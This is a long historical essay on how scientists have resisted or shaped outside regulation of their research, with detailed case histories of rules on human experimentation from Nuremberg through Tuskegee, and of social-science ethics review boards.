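# How Scientists Have Resisted or Shaped the Regulation of Their Own Fields

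## What counts as resisting or shaping regulation

Governments, cities and funding agencies sometimes limit which experiments scientists may do, where they may do them, whose approval they need, and what they may publish. The scientists affected usually join the debate. Since the middle of the twentieth century, medical and social researchers, biologists, cryptographers (who design and break codes) and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have all responded to such proposals with predictions about the danger or about how the rule would affect their field. Enough time has passed to check many of those predictions.

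Two biologists' later judgments of one event show why the checking takes care. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter published that July by eleven American scientists, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Such a temporary halt, whether agreed or ordered, is called a moratorium. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter but later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), which doesn't date the remark. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who chaired the group, had to defend it on American television in March 1977. "At that time it was the right thing to do," he said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Genetic Engineering*, and then admitted to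 second thoughts.

Berg and Watson disagreed less than the quotations suggest. By 1977 Berg, like Watson, thought the danger was smaller than he had feared, and he told his interviewer that the federal safety guidelines were excessive on the evidence then available. Watson was complaining about the spirit in which scientists had decided to call a halt, while Berg was defending the decision based on what they knew at the time. Neither remark was about whether a law would do harm. Berg had a much angrier opinion on that, and later in the same half-hour he called the effort to legislate a "hysterical attempt" to cover every possibility. He could have been right to defend the scientists' own halt and wrong to attack the limit politicians wanted to impose, or the reverse.

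### Kinds of external limit

An external limit is a restriction on research that someone outside the field sets or enforces. The main kinds differ in whom they bind.

A statute, a law passed by a legislature, can apply to everyone in the jurisdiction, whoever funds their work. In 1962 the US Congress amended its drug law to require informed consent in tests of experimental drugs, but according to the National Academies, physicians could skip consent if they judged it infeasible or against the patient's interest. Statutes on research usually leave the detail to officials. DeWitt Stetten, then deputy director for science at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the gene-splicing proposals of 1977 would let a cabinet member license laboratories, enter and inspect them, and subpoena their records.

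A funding condition binds only those who take a government's research money. In 1966 the US Public Health Service required every institution receiving its research grants to set up a committee to review federally funded research on people. These committees developed into institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve such research before it starts. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes federal policy in those years as shifting slowly from trust in the individual investigator to independent review. Today's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *To what does this policy apply?*, covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

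Stetten said compliance with the gene-splicing guidelines was not really voluntary, because the government had one very important sanction, "namely, money". He knew of no regulation of research without federal support, so in 1977 a drug company that paid for its own research could ignore the guidelines. Inside a university, however, a funding condition can cover much more than the grant it comes with. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation that takes NIH support for this kind of work must apply the guidelines to all its projects of the kind, including those NIH does not fund. An organisation that breaches them can have its awards suspended or lose them.

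City governments can regulate research that a federal funding condition doesn't cover. On 7 February 1977 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have their laboratories, voted nine to nothing for the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It made the federal guidelines local law for every gene-splicing experiment in the city, whether a company or a university ran it. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and the possible closure of their laboratory. The council also banned the most hazardous class of experiment outright. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower safety level, the change would apply in Cambridge only if a city committee approved it. But a local ordinance applies only within the city, so researchers can avoid it by moving.

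A secrecy order applies to a single invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents must keep an invention secret and withhold the patent when the head of a defence agency concludes that publication would damage national security, even if the government neither paid for the work nor owns any part of it. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner must renew it each time the agency affirms that the need continues. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* provision, anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Because the process starts with a patent application, it threatens scientists who want to patent a method more than those who only want to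 publish it.

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines exports in *Export* (2016) to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Regulators treat this as an export to that person's country and call it a "deemed export". An earlier version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), counted oral exchanges as a form of release. In a department with foreign graduate students, the controls can therefore limit who may attend a seminar on a covered subject.

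### How researchers respond

Scientists resist a limit when they try to stop it, weaken it or escape it, and they shape one when they try to change what it requires or who writes it. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) treats governance more broadly, as all the ways in which technologies are "shaped and steered", including how scientists train and what their colleagues expect of them. Her point is fair, but a definition that broad covers nearly everything scientists do. The responses below are all reactions to a limit that somebody has proposed or might soon propose.

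Some researchers deny the danger, and they may be right. Others turn to self-regulation, writing and enforcing their own rules. The 1974 letter is the famous example, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, despite many protests. AI researchers have tried milder versions. From 2020, the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading AI conference, required authors to include a statement on the ethical and social consequences of their work.

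Self-regulation is the hardest response to classify, because it can be both sincere caution and a defence against outsiders. Sundaram asks whether the biologists were merely forestalling harsher rules by being visibly first. Jia Yuan Loke, who searched for historical parallels to AI, thinks that avoiding outside regulation was a large motive for the 1975 conference that followed the moratorium. Loke also finds, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, that governments usually step in afterwards and make the scientists' rules official. But the biologists involved the government from the start. In the same letter, Berg and colleagues asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to devise guidelines.

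Lobbying means trying to persuade the people who will decide, through testimony, letters and private meetings. Berg lobbied a good deal, and told one California legislator that he was "unalterably opposed" to the intent of a state bill. Scientists who litigate ask a court to strike down the limit, as cryptographers did in the 1990s over export licences. Researchers who seek an exemption leave the rule in place for others and argue that their own field or kind of study falls outside its purpose, as social scientists have argued about ethics boards for decades.

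The last response is to ask for law. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who appeared opposite Berg in 1977, wanted the government to ban gene splicing altogether. Asking for law can also be a way of resisting it. A national statute may override state and local rules on the same matter, which is called federal pre-emption, so a researcher who fears fifty different state rules, or one very strict city, may campaign for a single mild national one. Scientists' statements about "regulation" in general are therefore a poor guide to what they want.

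### Four framings and four tests

The arguments that accompany these responses mostly fall into four framings. Suppose a state legislature proposes to license every laboratory that grows a newly discovered mould. The four sentences below are invented.

- Hysteria framing, the claim that the limit answers fear and not evidence: "Nobody has ever fallen ill from this mould, and the legislature has been watching too many films."
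- Prudence framing, the claim that a limit is sensible while a danger remains uncertain: "We don't know yet whether the spores survive outdoors, so let's have the licence until we do."
- Freedom framing, the claim that the limit violates free inquiry or free speech, whatever the danger: "The state has no business telling a scientist what she may grow."
- Competition framing, the claim that the limit will hand the field to rivals elsewhere: "Pass this bill and all the mould work will be in Toronto by Christmas."

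People mix these framings freely, and one person can apply opposite ones to different limits. Berg's group wrote in 1974 that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", which is almost word for word the prudence framing. Three years later he was using the hysteria framing against legislation. Watson switched framings on a single limit. He signed the call for a moratorium and then, as Witkowski and Stillman (2026) recall in *James D. Watson (1928–2025)*, argued vehemently against it at the 1975 conference.

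Some of these framings are easier to check than others. The competition framing is a forecast, which events will confirm or refute. The hysteria framing is partly a claim about other people's motives, and legislators can be acting out of fear even when the danger is real. The prudence framing can be right even if no harm occurs, just as a driver who didn't crash was still right to wear a seat belt. The freedom framing contains no forecast, so its defenders can be consistent even if the mould kills people. In practice, though, they tend to add a prediction of ruin, which can be checked.

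Four separate tests check whether the danger was real, whether the limit came into force, whether it did the damage its opponents forecast, and whether it lasted.

An imaginary mycologist, Dr Varga, testifies against a bill to license mould laboratories. She says that the mould is harmless and that licensing will close every mould laboratory in the state within two years. The legislature passes the bill anyway. Ten years later, nobody has fallen ill in her state or in the neighbouring state, which never required a licence. Eleven of her state's twelve mould laboratories are still open, and getting a licence takes three weeks. Dr Varga passes the hazard test but fails the cost test. Her admirers will remember what she said about the mould, her critics will remember what she said about closures, and both will say that events proved them right. If the legislature repeals the licence in the eleventh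 year, that answers the durability question but doesn't count in her favour, because she made no forecast about how long the licence would last.

Without the neighbouring state in the example, a supporter of the bill could say that the licence was the reason nobody fell ill, and Dr Varga would have no good reply. Such a clear comparison is seldom available in real disputes. The cost test has a similar problem. When a bill fails, nobody finds out what it would have cost, so people who predicted disaster can go on believing they averted one. Even when a limit takes effect, some of its cost lies in experiments that nobody attempted, and those are hard to count.

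### The four cases

| Field | Years | Who proposed the limit | What it would have restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and social research on people | 1947 to today | Judges at the Nuremberg trials, then the US Congress and federal health agencies | Studies on people without their consent or without a committee's prior approval |
| Gene splicing | 1971 to 1982 | City councils, state legislators and members of Congress | Recombinant DNA experiments, through licences, inspections and local bans |
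| Cryptography | 1975 to 2000 | The National Security Agency (the US code-breaking service) and other parts of the federal government | Publication of papers without government review, export of encryption software, and encryption to which the government had no access |
| AI | 1960 to 2026 | State, national and European legislators, mostly since 2023, and some AI researchers | Mainly the training and release of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time |

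These four cases belong together because in each, outsiders proposed to restrict the research itself or the sharing of it, not merely the sale of a finished product. In each, prominent researchers also made forecasts on the record under their own names. The dangers differ: an injured patient, an escaped organism, an enemy message that can't be read, and a machine that its makers cannot control. A pattern found in all four would therefore have little to do with the peculiarities of one science. However, the cases are not fully independent. AI researchers knew the biologists' story, and in 2017 they held their own conference at Asilomar, the Californian site of the biologists' 1975 meeting, and named their principles after the site.

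They are also a small, hand-picked, mostly American sample. Loke's search shows how much judgment goes into such a list. He started with 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, scored them with ratings he called highly subjective, and ended with six cases, many of them from biotechnology. The table omits several well-known disputes, such as those over animal experiments and embryonic stem cells. It also omits all the limits that researchers accepted without a fight, which leave far less to study.

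## Medical researchers and rules on human experiments, 1947 to 1974

American judges wrote the first modern code for experiments on people at the Nuremberg trial of 23 Nazi physicians and officials, most of whom had taken part in experiments on prisoners. The trial ran from December 1946 to August 1947. The judges convicted fifteen defendants and sentenced seven of them to death. They also included in the judgment ten principles that became known as the Nuremberg Code, all of which are printed in *Who Shall Decide When Doctors Disagree* (Ratnoff, 1975). The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Others require animal experiments beforehand, forbid work that the researcher has reason to think will kill or disable, and let the subject stop the experiment at any time.

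Much of the wording of the Nuremberg Code came from American medicine. According to Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, the judges took most of the important provisions from Andrew Ivy, a physician who had experimented on people and whom the American Medical Association (AMA) sent to the trial as its expert. The AMA's governing body approved a shorter version of Ivy's rules two days after the trial opened, and its journal printed them among other items of business. The judges asserted that scientists already widely understood these principles, which leads Moreno to wonder why anyone needed to write them down.

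### What governed research on patients

The Code bound almost nobody in the United States. According to Frankel's (1972) history of the federal rules, *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, no federal or state statute specifically regulated experiments on people before 1950. Lawyers had to guess at the law from a few malpractice cases. In 1871 a New York court warned against "reckless experiments". In 1935 a Michigan court acknowledged that medicine needed some experimentation, but required that the patient know and consent and that the doctor not stray too far from accepted methods. These cases concerned bad treatment, so they gave little guidance to researchers whose experiments weren't meant to help the patient.

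NIH wrote rules for its own research hospital, the Clinical Center, when it opened in 1953. A committee reviewed every project that used healthy volunteers, but it reviewed projects on patients only if someone referred them as unusually hazardous or as departures from accepted practice. James Shannon, a former director of NIH, told Frankel that officials had thought it would be intrusive for an administrative body to come between doctor and patient. The rules did not cover research outside the hospital. When NIH gave money to a university, panels of scientists judged the project's merit but did not have to apply any set of ethical principles. The investigator could then work for up to seven years, guided by his own conscience and whatever guidelines his institution had.

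Researchers' reactions to the Nuremberg Code depended in good part on whether they studied healthy volunteers or patients. In 1995 a presidential committee, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), reported on secret and unethical government research during the Cold War. Its staff interviewed leading researchers of the 1940s and 1950s. Those who had worked with healthy subjects could point to a tradition of consent dating at least to Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments at the turn of the century. Those who had worked with the sick relied on an older tradition of faith in the physician's wisdom and good intentions.

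Moreno, who served on the committee's staff, gives four reasons why American physicians thought the Code didn't concern them. They thought the Nazi doctors' conduct was too extreme to have any bearing on civilised scientists. They saw concentration camps as nothing like hospitals or even ordinary prisons. They believed the Hippocratic tradition was enough for the profession to police itself. And an absolute requirement for consent would have ruled out research on children, which doctors had been doing for years. Jay Katz, a physician who later served on ACHRE, summed up the prevailing attitude as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians".

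The point about children was serious, and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki partly addressed it in 1964 by treating research that might benefit a patient more flexibly than research that could not. The rest amounted to a claim that other people commit abuses, and nobody had gathered evidence on whether that was true.

Some government officials took the Code more seriously than the profession did. In 1950 a joint panel of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department discussed using prisoner volunteers to find out how much radiation the crew of a nuclear-powered aircraft could stand. Shields Warren, the Commission's head of biology and medicine, objected that Americans had only recently finished "trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". Two years later a Pentagon lawyer, Stephen Jackson, concluded that the department would have to apply the Code's principles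 in full because they already had international legal standing. On 26 February 1953 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, made them policy for experiments connected with atomic, biological and chemical warfare. His memorandum was top secret, which would have made it harder for physicians to learn of it.

### Harvard and the Army's clause

The Nuremberg Code finally reached university researchers through the Army's medical research contracts. In 1961 administrators at Harvard Medical School noticed a new clause in these contracts that essentially repeated the Code and applied it to outside researchers working with Army money. NIH would later impose the same kind of funding condition on all the researchers it funded.

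Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, wrote the school's objections, which Moreno reports from ACHRE's findings. Gardella argued that the judges had conceived the Code with Nazi atrocities in mind and that it was "not necessarily pertinent to or adequate for" American medical research. He also doubted whether sick people could understand complicated information well enough to give the consent that the clause demanded. The first objection is a milder version of the hysteria framing, since it treats the rule as a response to something that had not happened in America. The second, a practical objection, has held up much better. Ratnoff, a lawyer who wanted stronger protection for subjects, conceded in 1975 that fully informed consent was unattainable.

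When Gardella took the matter to the school's administrative board in 1962, one of its members, the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, agreed to draft a statement of Harvard's own principles, which relied less on consent than on the relationship between patient and physician. The Army soon let Harvard put this statement into its contracts in place of the Nuremberg language. The researchers had replaced an external limit with self-regulation through a few letters and meetings.

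In 1952 Beecher wrote to a Navy colleague that he was "much concerned about some moral problems growing out of human experimentation". Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* records that he had done research on LSD, and that the chief American army surgeon in Europe had warned him that medical research aimed at mind control violated the Nuremberg Code. He objected to the Army's clause because he thought it would fail. In a talk in March 1965, quoted in ACHRE's notes, he attacked the "naive assumption implicit in the Nuremberg Code" that consent was easy to get. He thought that researchers who found the requirement impossible would treat it cavalierly and often ignore it.

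### Beecher's twenty-two cases

Beecher published his evidence as *Ethics and Clinical Research* in the New England Journal of Medicine in June 1966. He found his cases in medical journals, where researchers had described their own experiments. He first collected 17 doubtful studies and soon had 50, which cited 186 more that looked likely. He also reviewed 100 consecutive studies on people published in one excellent journal in 1964, and judged 12 of them unethical. He printed only 22 cases for reasons of space, and left out the researchers' names.

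In one study, military doctors gave a placebo to 109 of the servicemen they were treating for streptococcal throat infections, although penicillin was known to prevent rheumatic fever, a complication that can damage the heart. Two of those men developed rheumatic fever and one a kidney disease. In another, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children at the Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for the mentally disabled. The parents had agreed, but the published account didn't mention what they had been told about the risks. In a third, doctors studying immunity injected live cancer cells into 22 hospital patients in Brooklyn and told them only that they were receiving some cells.

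Beecher's complaint was limited to experiments that might benefit society but harm the person they were done on. *Time* reported in July 1966, in *The Ethics of Human Experiments*, that he did not object to a physician trying a new drug or operation for a patient's own benefit.

Many colleagues were furious. According to the historian David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside*, Thomas Chalmers, another prominent physician, thought that Beecher had exaggerated, and others complained that he was judging old studies by newer standards. The charge of exaggeration is hard to settle because the figure of twelve in a hundred rested on Beecher's reading alone. The complaint about standards is weaker, since the AMA had adopted Ivy's rules, including consent, in 1946, long before the 1964 studies.

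The profession's response to two of the cases is better evidence on whether it could police itself. New York State's Board of Regents disciplined Chester Southam, who ran the cancer-cell study. The American Association for Cancer Research then elected him vice president in 1967, and he became president a year later. When the Willowbrook study became a public controversy in 1971, the editors of The Lancet in London condemned it, while the editors of the two leading American medical journals defended it.

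Even after documenting these cases, Beecher didn't ask for a law. He wanted researchers to seek consent, but he thought the more reliable safeguard was "an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible investigator". His own cases raise doubts about that safeguard, because the investigators were mostly respected people at good institutions, and their colleagues, reviewers and editors had read the papers and seen nothing wrong.

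### The order of February 1966

Beecher's 1965 talk was one of several pressures that led the US Public Health Service, the parent body of NIH, to order committee review. Rothman's history opens its story with Beecher ("Change began with a whistle-blower and a scandal"), but this is too simple, because the Service issued its order four months before his article appeared. Administrators had their own reasons to act. NIH staff had been surveying the ethics of clinical research since 1964. The Brooklyn case had led to a lawsuit, which worried NIH's lawyers because the Service had helped to pay for the study. In June 1965 Senator Jacob Javits wrote to the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, concerned that the drug law's consent rule didn't cover research without drugs.

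Stewart (1966), in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*, set out the policy in stages:

1. On 3 December 1965 the National Advisory Health Council, which advised the Service, resolved that it should support research on people only if an investigator's colleagues reviewed his judgment beforehand.
2. On 8 February 1966 William Stewart, the Surgeon General, made this a condition of new, renewed and continuing research grants. Each application had to describe a committee that would decide independently on the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods of getting consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.
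3. On 1 July he extended the condition to almost all of the Service's grants and awards. An institution could now give one general assurance in place of a description with every application. Committee members could have no vested interest in the project, and the institution had to keep written records of reviews and of consent.
4. From 1 November the Service refused applications for research on people from any institution without an approved assurance.
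5. On 12 December he confirmed that the policy covered the behavioural and social sciences, which was to cause trouble for decades.

The order left nearly everything else to the universities and hospitals, which chose the committee's members, its procedures and how to make investigators follow its advice. It did not precisely define key terms such as "informed consent". Eugene Confrey, who ran NIH's grants division, explained the reasoning in *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects* (1968). He wrote that the federal government could not supervise tens of thousands of grants and contracts, and should not. It would judge how an institution protected people and normally leave individual decisions to the institution.

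Grantees asked why the Public Health Service didn't leave standards to professional bodies, whether it was taking over decisions that belonged to universities, and whether professors would refuse to sit on the committees. They also asked whether surveillance meant putting a television camera on every experiment. Confrey admitted that "surveillance" was probably an unfortunate word. By July 1967 more than 1,000 institutions had sent in assurances and none had refused. Confrey acknowledged that they might have agreed with the policy or might have been afraid of losing their grants.

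A committee drawn from the investigator's own institution was a mild external limit, because the government required the committee but colleagues made the decisions. In 1968 Senate testimony quoted by Frankel, Stewart described it as a middle course, meant to avoid both "direct federal intervention, case by case" and the dangers of leaving the decision to one scientist.

### The Senate hearings of 1968

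Stewart was testifying on a resolution from Senator Walter Mondale, a Minnesota Democrat who wanted to go further. In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard had performed the first transplant of a human heart, and the Stanford biochemist Arthur Kornberg had announced that his laboratory had made working copies of a virus's DNA. Mondale proposed a national commission to study the ethical, legal and social implications of such work. The U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Health Science and Society* (1968) lists seven days of hearings on the resolution between 7 March and 2 April.

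The commission was to study and report for a year, but some surgeons imagined a body that would rule on each transplant and certify each donor's death, as Time reported that March. Barnard attacked this imagined version in Washington, telling the senators that a commission "to control your doctors" would be an insult to those doctors. He also framed the issue as competition, forecasting that in a few years American surgeons would lag so badly that they "would never be able to catch up with me".

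Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut senator, argued for outside involvement because the public was paying for very expensive operations through research grants, and he was uneasy about letting doctors make all the decisions. Barnard replied that the public also paid for wars, and that generals made the decisions. The audience applauded, but the analogy was poor, since in the United States elected civilians decide whether to fight, and generals answer to them.

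Owen Wangensteen, who had trained Barnard at the University of Minnesota, made a more careful argument. He said a commission was unnecessary because researchers with federal money already had to get a committee's approval before any new surgical venture involving patients. His objection fits none of the four framings. He didn't deny the danger or claim a right to be left alone, but used the existing mild limit, introduced two years earlier, as a reason to refuse a stronger one. Walton Lillehei, another of Barnard's teachers, made a plainer claim to authority outside the hearing, saying that decisions on transplants were better left to the people doing the work than to "self-appointed critics".

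Doctors were divided. Three eminent cardiologists, including the new president of the American College of Cardiology, had called for a moratorium of at least three months on heart transplants. Barnard said, when asked, that he would not observe one.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, gave the most interesting testimony. In Lederberg (1968), in *Hearings on the human impact of advance in biological science*, he wanted Congress to create a commission and to narrow its job. It should educate the public and recommend how society might reach decisions. It should not, after a year's work, hand down prescriptions about "the biological policy of the human species". He gave several reasons, which belong under different framings:

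- Slogans such as "genetic tampering" didn't help anyone to think. This was the hysteria framing, though he aimed it at the language of the debate and conceded that the questions mattered.
- A government that claimed to protect people from new technology might hide "the most pernicious intrusions of the state into individual freedom". This was the freedom framing.
- Early guidelines might "lock us in to contemporary values". In his second appearance, on 28 March, Lederberg asked the senators to suppose that such a commission had set rules on birth control or abortion ten or twenty years before.

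The last argument reverses the prudence framing by treating uncertainty as a reason to delay setting a rule. He also applied it to experiments on people, and would return to it when biologists wrote rules for gene splicing. Since many public and professional groups were already discussing the rights of patients and subjects, he saw little merit in asking a commission for binding answers. He thought the commission should check whether the right questions were being asked and whether reasonable processes were under way.

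Congress didn't create the commission that year.

### Tuskegee and the Act of 1974

On 26 July 1972 the New York Times reported that the Public Health Service had left syphilis untreated in a group of black men in Alabama for forty years to observe the course of the disease. The Service had begun the Tuskegee study in 1932 with about 400 infected men, and continued it after 1966, when it began requiring universities to protect their research subjects.

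Ratnoff describes what emerged when two of the men testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1973. Nobody had told the men that they had syphilis or that they were in a study. They were told that they had "bad blood", and doctors gave them injections that they believed were treatment. The Service kept them coming back with free medicine, meals, car trips to hospital and help with burial costs. An effective treatment existed when the study began. When penicillin replaced it and the government campaigned to get the drug to every American with syphilis, the study's sponsors told these men not to seek penicillin. The government later settled the men's lawsuit, paying each survivor $37,500.

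The Tuskegee study undermined all the arguments that the profession had relied on since 1947. It had taken place in the American South, in peacetime, under American physicians. They had published papers about it, so the profession had had the chance to police itself. Stewart's 1966 order didn't stop the study because it covered institutions receiving grants, and he extended similar requirements to the Service's own research only in October 1967. Even then, a panel of doctors that the Service convened in 1969 shared the investigators' assumptions and advised it to continue the study.

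Three senators offered different remedies in 1973. Javits wanted to turn the existing grant policy into regulations backed by federal law. Hubert Humphrey wanted a separate federal agency to regulate human experiments, with powers like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission over the stock market. Mondale reintroduced his proposal for a study commission. Edward Kennedy, who chaired the hearings, had held earlier ones in 1971 on a similar commission. Those also covered experiments at the University of Cincinnati that exposed cancer patients to whole-body radiation for the Defense Department.

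In May 1974 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the Public Health Service, issued its policy as formal regulations. The National Research Act, which became law on 12 July, required institutions applying for the Service's research money to have review boards. It also created a national commission to recommend principles and rules for research on people. The agency Humphrey had proposed was never created. The result was close to a combination of Javits's and Mondale's bills, and it was still only a condition of funding.

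### The forecasts and what happened

The physicians who thought the Nuremberg Code irrelevant to American research were wrong about the danger to subjects. Besides the Tuskegee study, there were the experiments ACHRE investigated, in which government-funded researchers injected hospital patients with plutonium, fed radioactive breakfast cereal to adolescents in an institution and irradiated the testicles of prisoners. It is unclear how common abuse was. Ratnoff thought that such cases were exceptions to the conscientious work of thousands of doctors, and she may have been right. But American doctors could be trusted without rules only if the exceptions came to light and stopped, and the worst of them, Tuskegee, ran for forty years.

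Surgeons transplanted about a hundred hearts in 1968, and most of the patients died within months because their bodies rejected the new organ. By the early 1970s nearly all the surgical teams had given up the operation. The cardiologists had asked for a three-month pause, and most surgeons stopped for several years without any commission telling them to. That supports the cardiologists on the danger, but it also gives some support to Lillehei, since the surgeons did eventually stop.

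Barnard's forecast of disaster can be checked only in part. Congress never gave a commission power over individual operations, so nobody knows what that would have done to American surgery. Congress did create a commission to study and recommend, which was all Mondale had proposed, and American surgeons didn't fall behind. A team at Stanford kept transplanting hearts through the 1970s and led the field. Barnard had warned against a power that Mondale hadn't proposed, and neither his audience nor the press reports did much to point out the difference. The worry that professors would refuse to sit on review committees had proved unfounded sooner. Confrey saw little sign of reluctance when he reported on the order in October 1967, twenty months after Stewart issued it.

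Opponents of a commission blocked it in 1968 but failed to do so in 1974. Wangensteen's argument was reasonable given what he knew, because the committees he described did exist, and supporters of a commission said nothing in 1968 that refuted it. A newspaper story refuted it in 1972 by exposing a study that the committees had never reached. The story also showed that Lederberg had been wrong to trust that the discussion of patients' rights was already in good hands.

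Lederberg had warned that hasty guidelines would fix the values of the moment, and the three things that Stewart told committees to examine in 1966 have lasted. A 1975 law review note, *HEW Proposed Policy on the Protection of Human Subjects*, describes them as central to all the department's rules, and they remain recognisable in the rules that review boards apply today. Congress hurried the new commission on one subject. The Act barred the department from supporting most research on living human fetuses until the commission reported, and gave it four months to do so. That moratorium ended in 1975. The commission took until 1979 to finish its general principles, far longer than the single year that had alarmed Lederberg. The value it fixed most firmly was that researchers should ask people before experimenting on them.

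## Social scientists and research ethics boards, 1974 to today

The officials who ordered committee review in 1966 were thinking mainly of medicine, yet by the mid-1970s sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists at many universities needed a committee's approval to interview anyone. Scholars disagree about how this happened. Laura Stark argues that officials meant to regulate social researchers from the outset, while some critics of the boards assume that officials included social researchers by mistake. Schrag (2009) read the officials' memos in the National Archives for *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* and concluded that they had thought about the social sciences, "just not very hard". Schrag, a historian, also campaigns against the boards, but his account rests largely on what their defenders wrote to one another at the time.

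### From medicine to conversation

Dael Wolfle, who sat on the council whose resolution led to the 1966 order, later wrote that its members had certainly not intended to cover surveys, questionnaires or records. But Shannon, the NIH director, said the scientist with a needle was less of a problem than the one who "probes into the sex life of an insecure person". When NIH consulted social scientists in June 1966, they worried that committees would be over-zealous, that rival colleagues would use them to settle scores, or that they would become a rubber stamp. The Public Health Service included the social sciences anyway.

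The hearings that followed the Tuskegee scandal barely touched on social research. The senators' one non-medical worry was behaviour modification (such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with rewards and punishments), especially in prisons and mental hospitals, which is how "behavioral" research got into the 1974 Act. Officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare feared that Congress would create the separate agency Humphrey wanted, so they hurried out their own regulations in May 1974. These applied to any research the department funded that put people at risk, including the risk of "social injury". Some colleagues asked the officials to leave social science out. Charles McCarthy, an NIH official who later ran the office overseeing the boards, admitted that the rush had produced "a set of flawed regulations".

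The national commission that the Act created broadened the scope of review in 1978. It defined research as a formal investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject was anyone about whom an investigator obtained identifiable private information, or data "through intervention or interaction with the person". This definition covered conversations and did not mention risk. The commission also wanted every institution with federal health money to review all its research on people, whoever paid for it. Its staff sociologist warned that it was extending the rules to educational research it had not examined in detail.

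### How a board works

The commission set out the three principles behind review in *The Belmont Report*, which the department published in 1979. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, and so requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks, and so governs how researchers choose their subjects.

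A researcher sends the board a protocol, a written plan of the study's aims and procedures, usually with the consent form that subjects will sign. Some studies are exempt. Others get expedited review, in which one member decides for the board, and the rest go to a full meeting. The 1974 rules required a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, who could not all belong to the institution or to one profession, according to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), which contains the commission's report on the boards.

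Board members judged the three matters that Stewart listed in 1966, but could now weigh the risks against the importance of the knowledge as well as any benefit to the subject. They could require a new consent form, a different way of choosing subjects, stronger confidentiality or a change in the design, and they had to review risky projects at intervals. The commission thought the board's decision should be final within its institution, with appeals limited to claims of unfairness. Today a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

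Between 1974 and 1978 the department never ended a grant because an institution had broken these rules. Individual researchers had more to fear from their own universities, which can withhold money, degrees or promotion from those who ignore the board.

### Ithiel de Sola Pool's campaign

In 1975 the board at MIT told a part-time assistant professor that he could not interview Boston activists who were breaking the law to fight school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, was outraged and became the best-known opponent of the rules. He titled his 1980 article *Censoring research*. He saw the issue as one of freedom and objected to boards reviewing research before it took place. A libel court punishes a writer for harm already done, but a board that must approve an interview can prevent it from happening.

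Pool's ally Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's review board, argued similarly. He acknowledged that interviews could humiliate people and that breaches of confidence might do worse, but he called such harm "the necessary price for a free society" and compared social scientists with the reporters who had uncovered Watergate. He proposed letting competent adults take part in any study without prior review unless the study involved deceit, intrusion on their persons, or the withholding of resources they were used to or needed. By November 1979, twelve scholarly and educational associations had endorsed the proposal.

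The department was divided too. Peter Hamilton, its deputy general counsel, argued that most surveys were innocuous and that searching all of them for the harmful one would distract boards from dangerous research. Gerald Klerman, who headed the federal mental health agency, replied that a leak about someone's mental illness or childhood behaviour could stigmatise them for life. NIH officials added that people could lose jobs, credit or family relationships. These were reasonable fears, but Schrag found that neither Klerman nor NIH gave an example of a harmful project, or of a board that had prevented one. In August 1979 the department published two possible lists of exemptions and asked for comments. About 85 percent of those who compared the lists preferred Hamilton's.

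McCarthy made the defenders' boldest case in late 1980, writing that if there were few documented abuses in social research, it was because the policy was working. This argument could not be disproved, since a scandal would also have shown the need for review. He argued more persuasively that risks people take on their own initiative differ from risks they take at the request of an investigator spending public money. The commission had argued that researchers should not be the sole judges of their own projects because they always have an interest in the knowledge. That reasoning applies to sociologists as much as to surgeons, but it does not settle whether researchers should need a committee's permission in advance.

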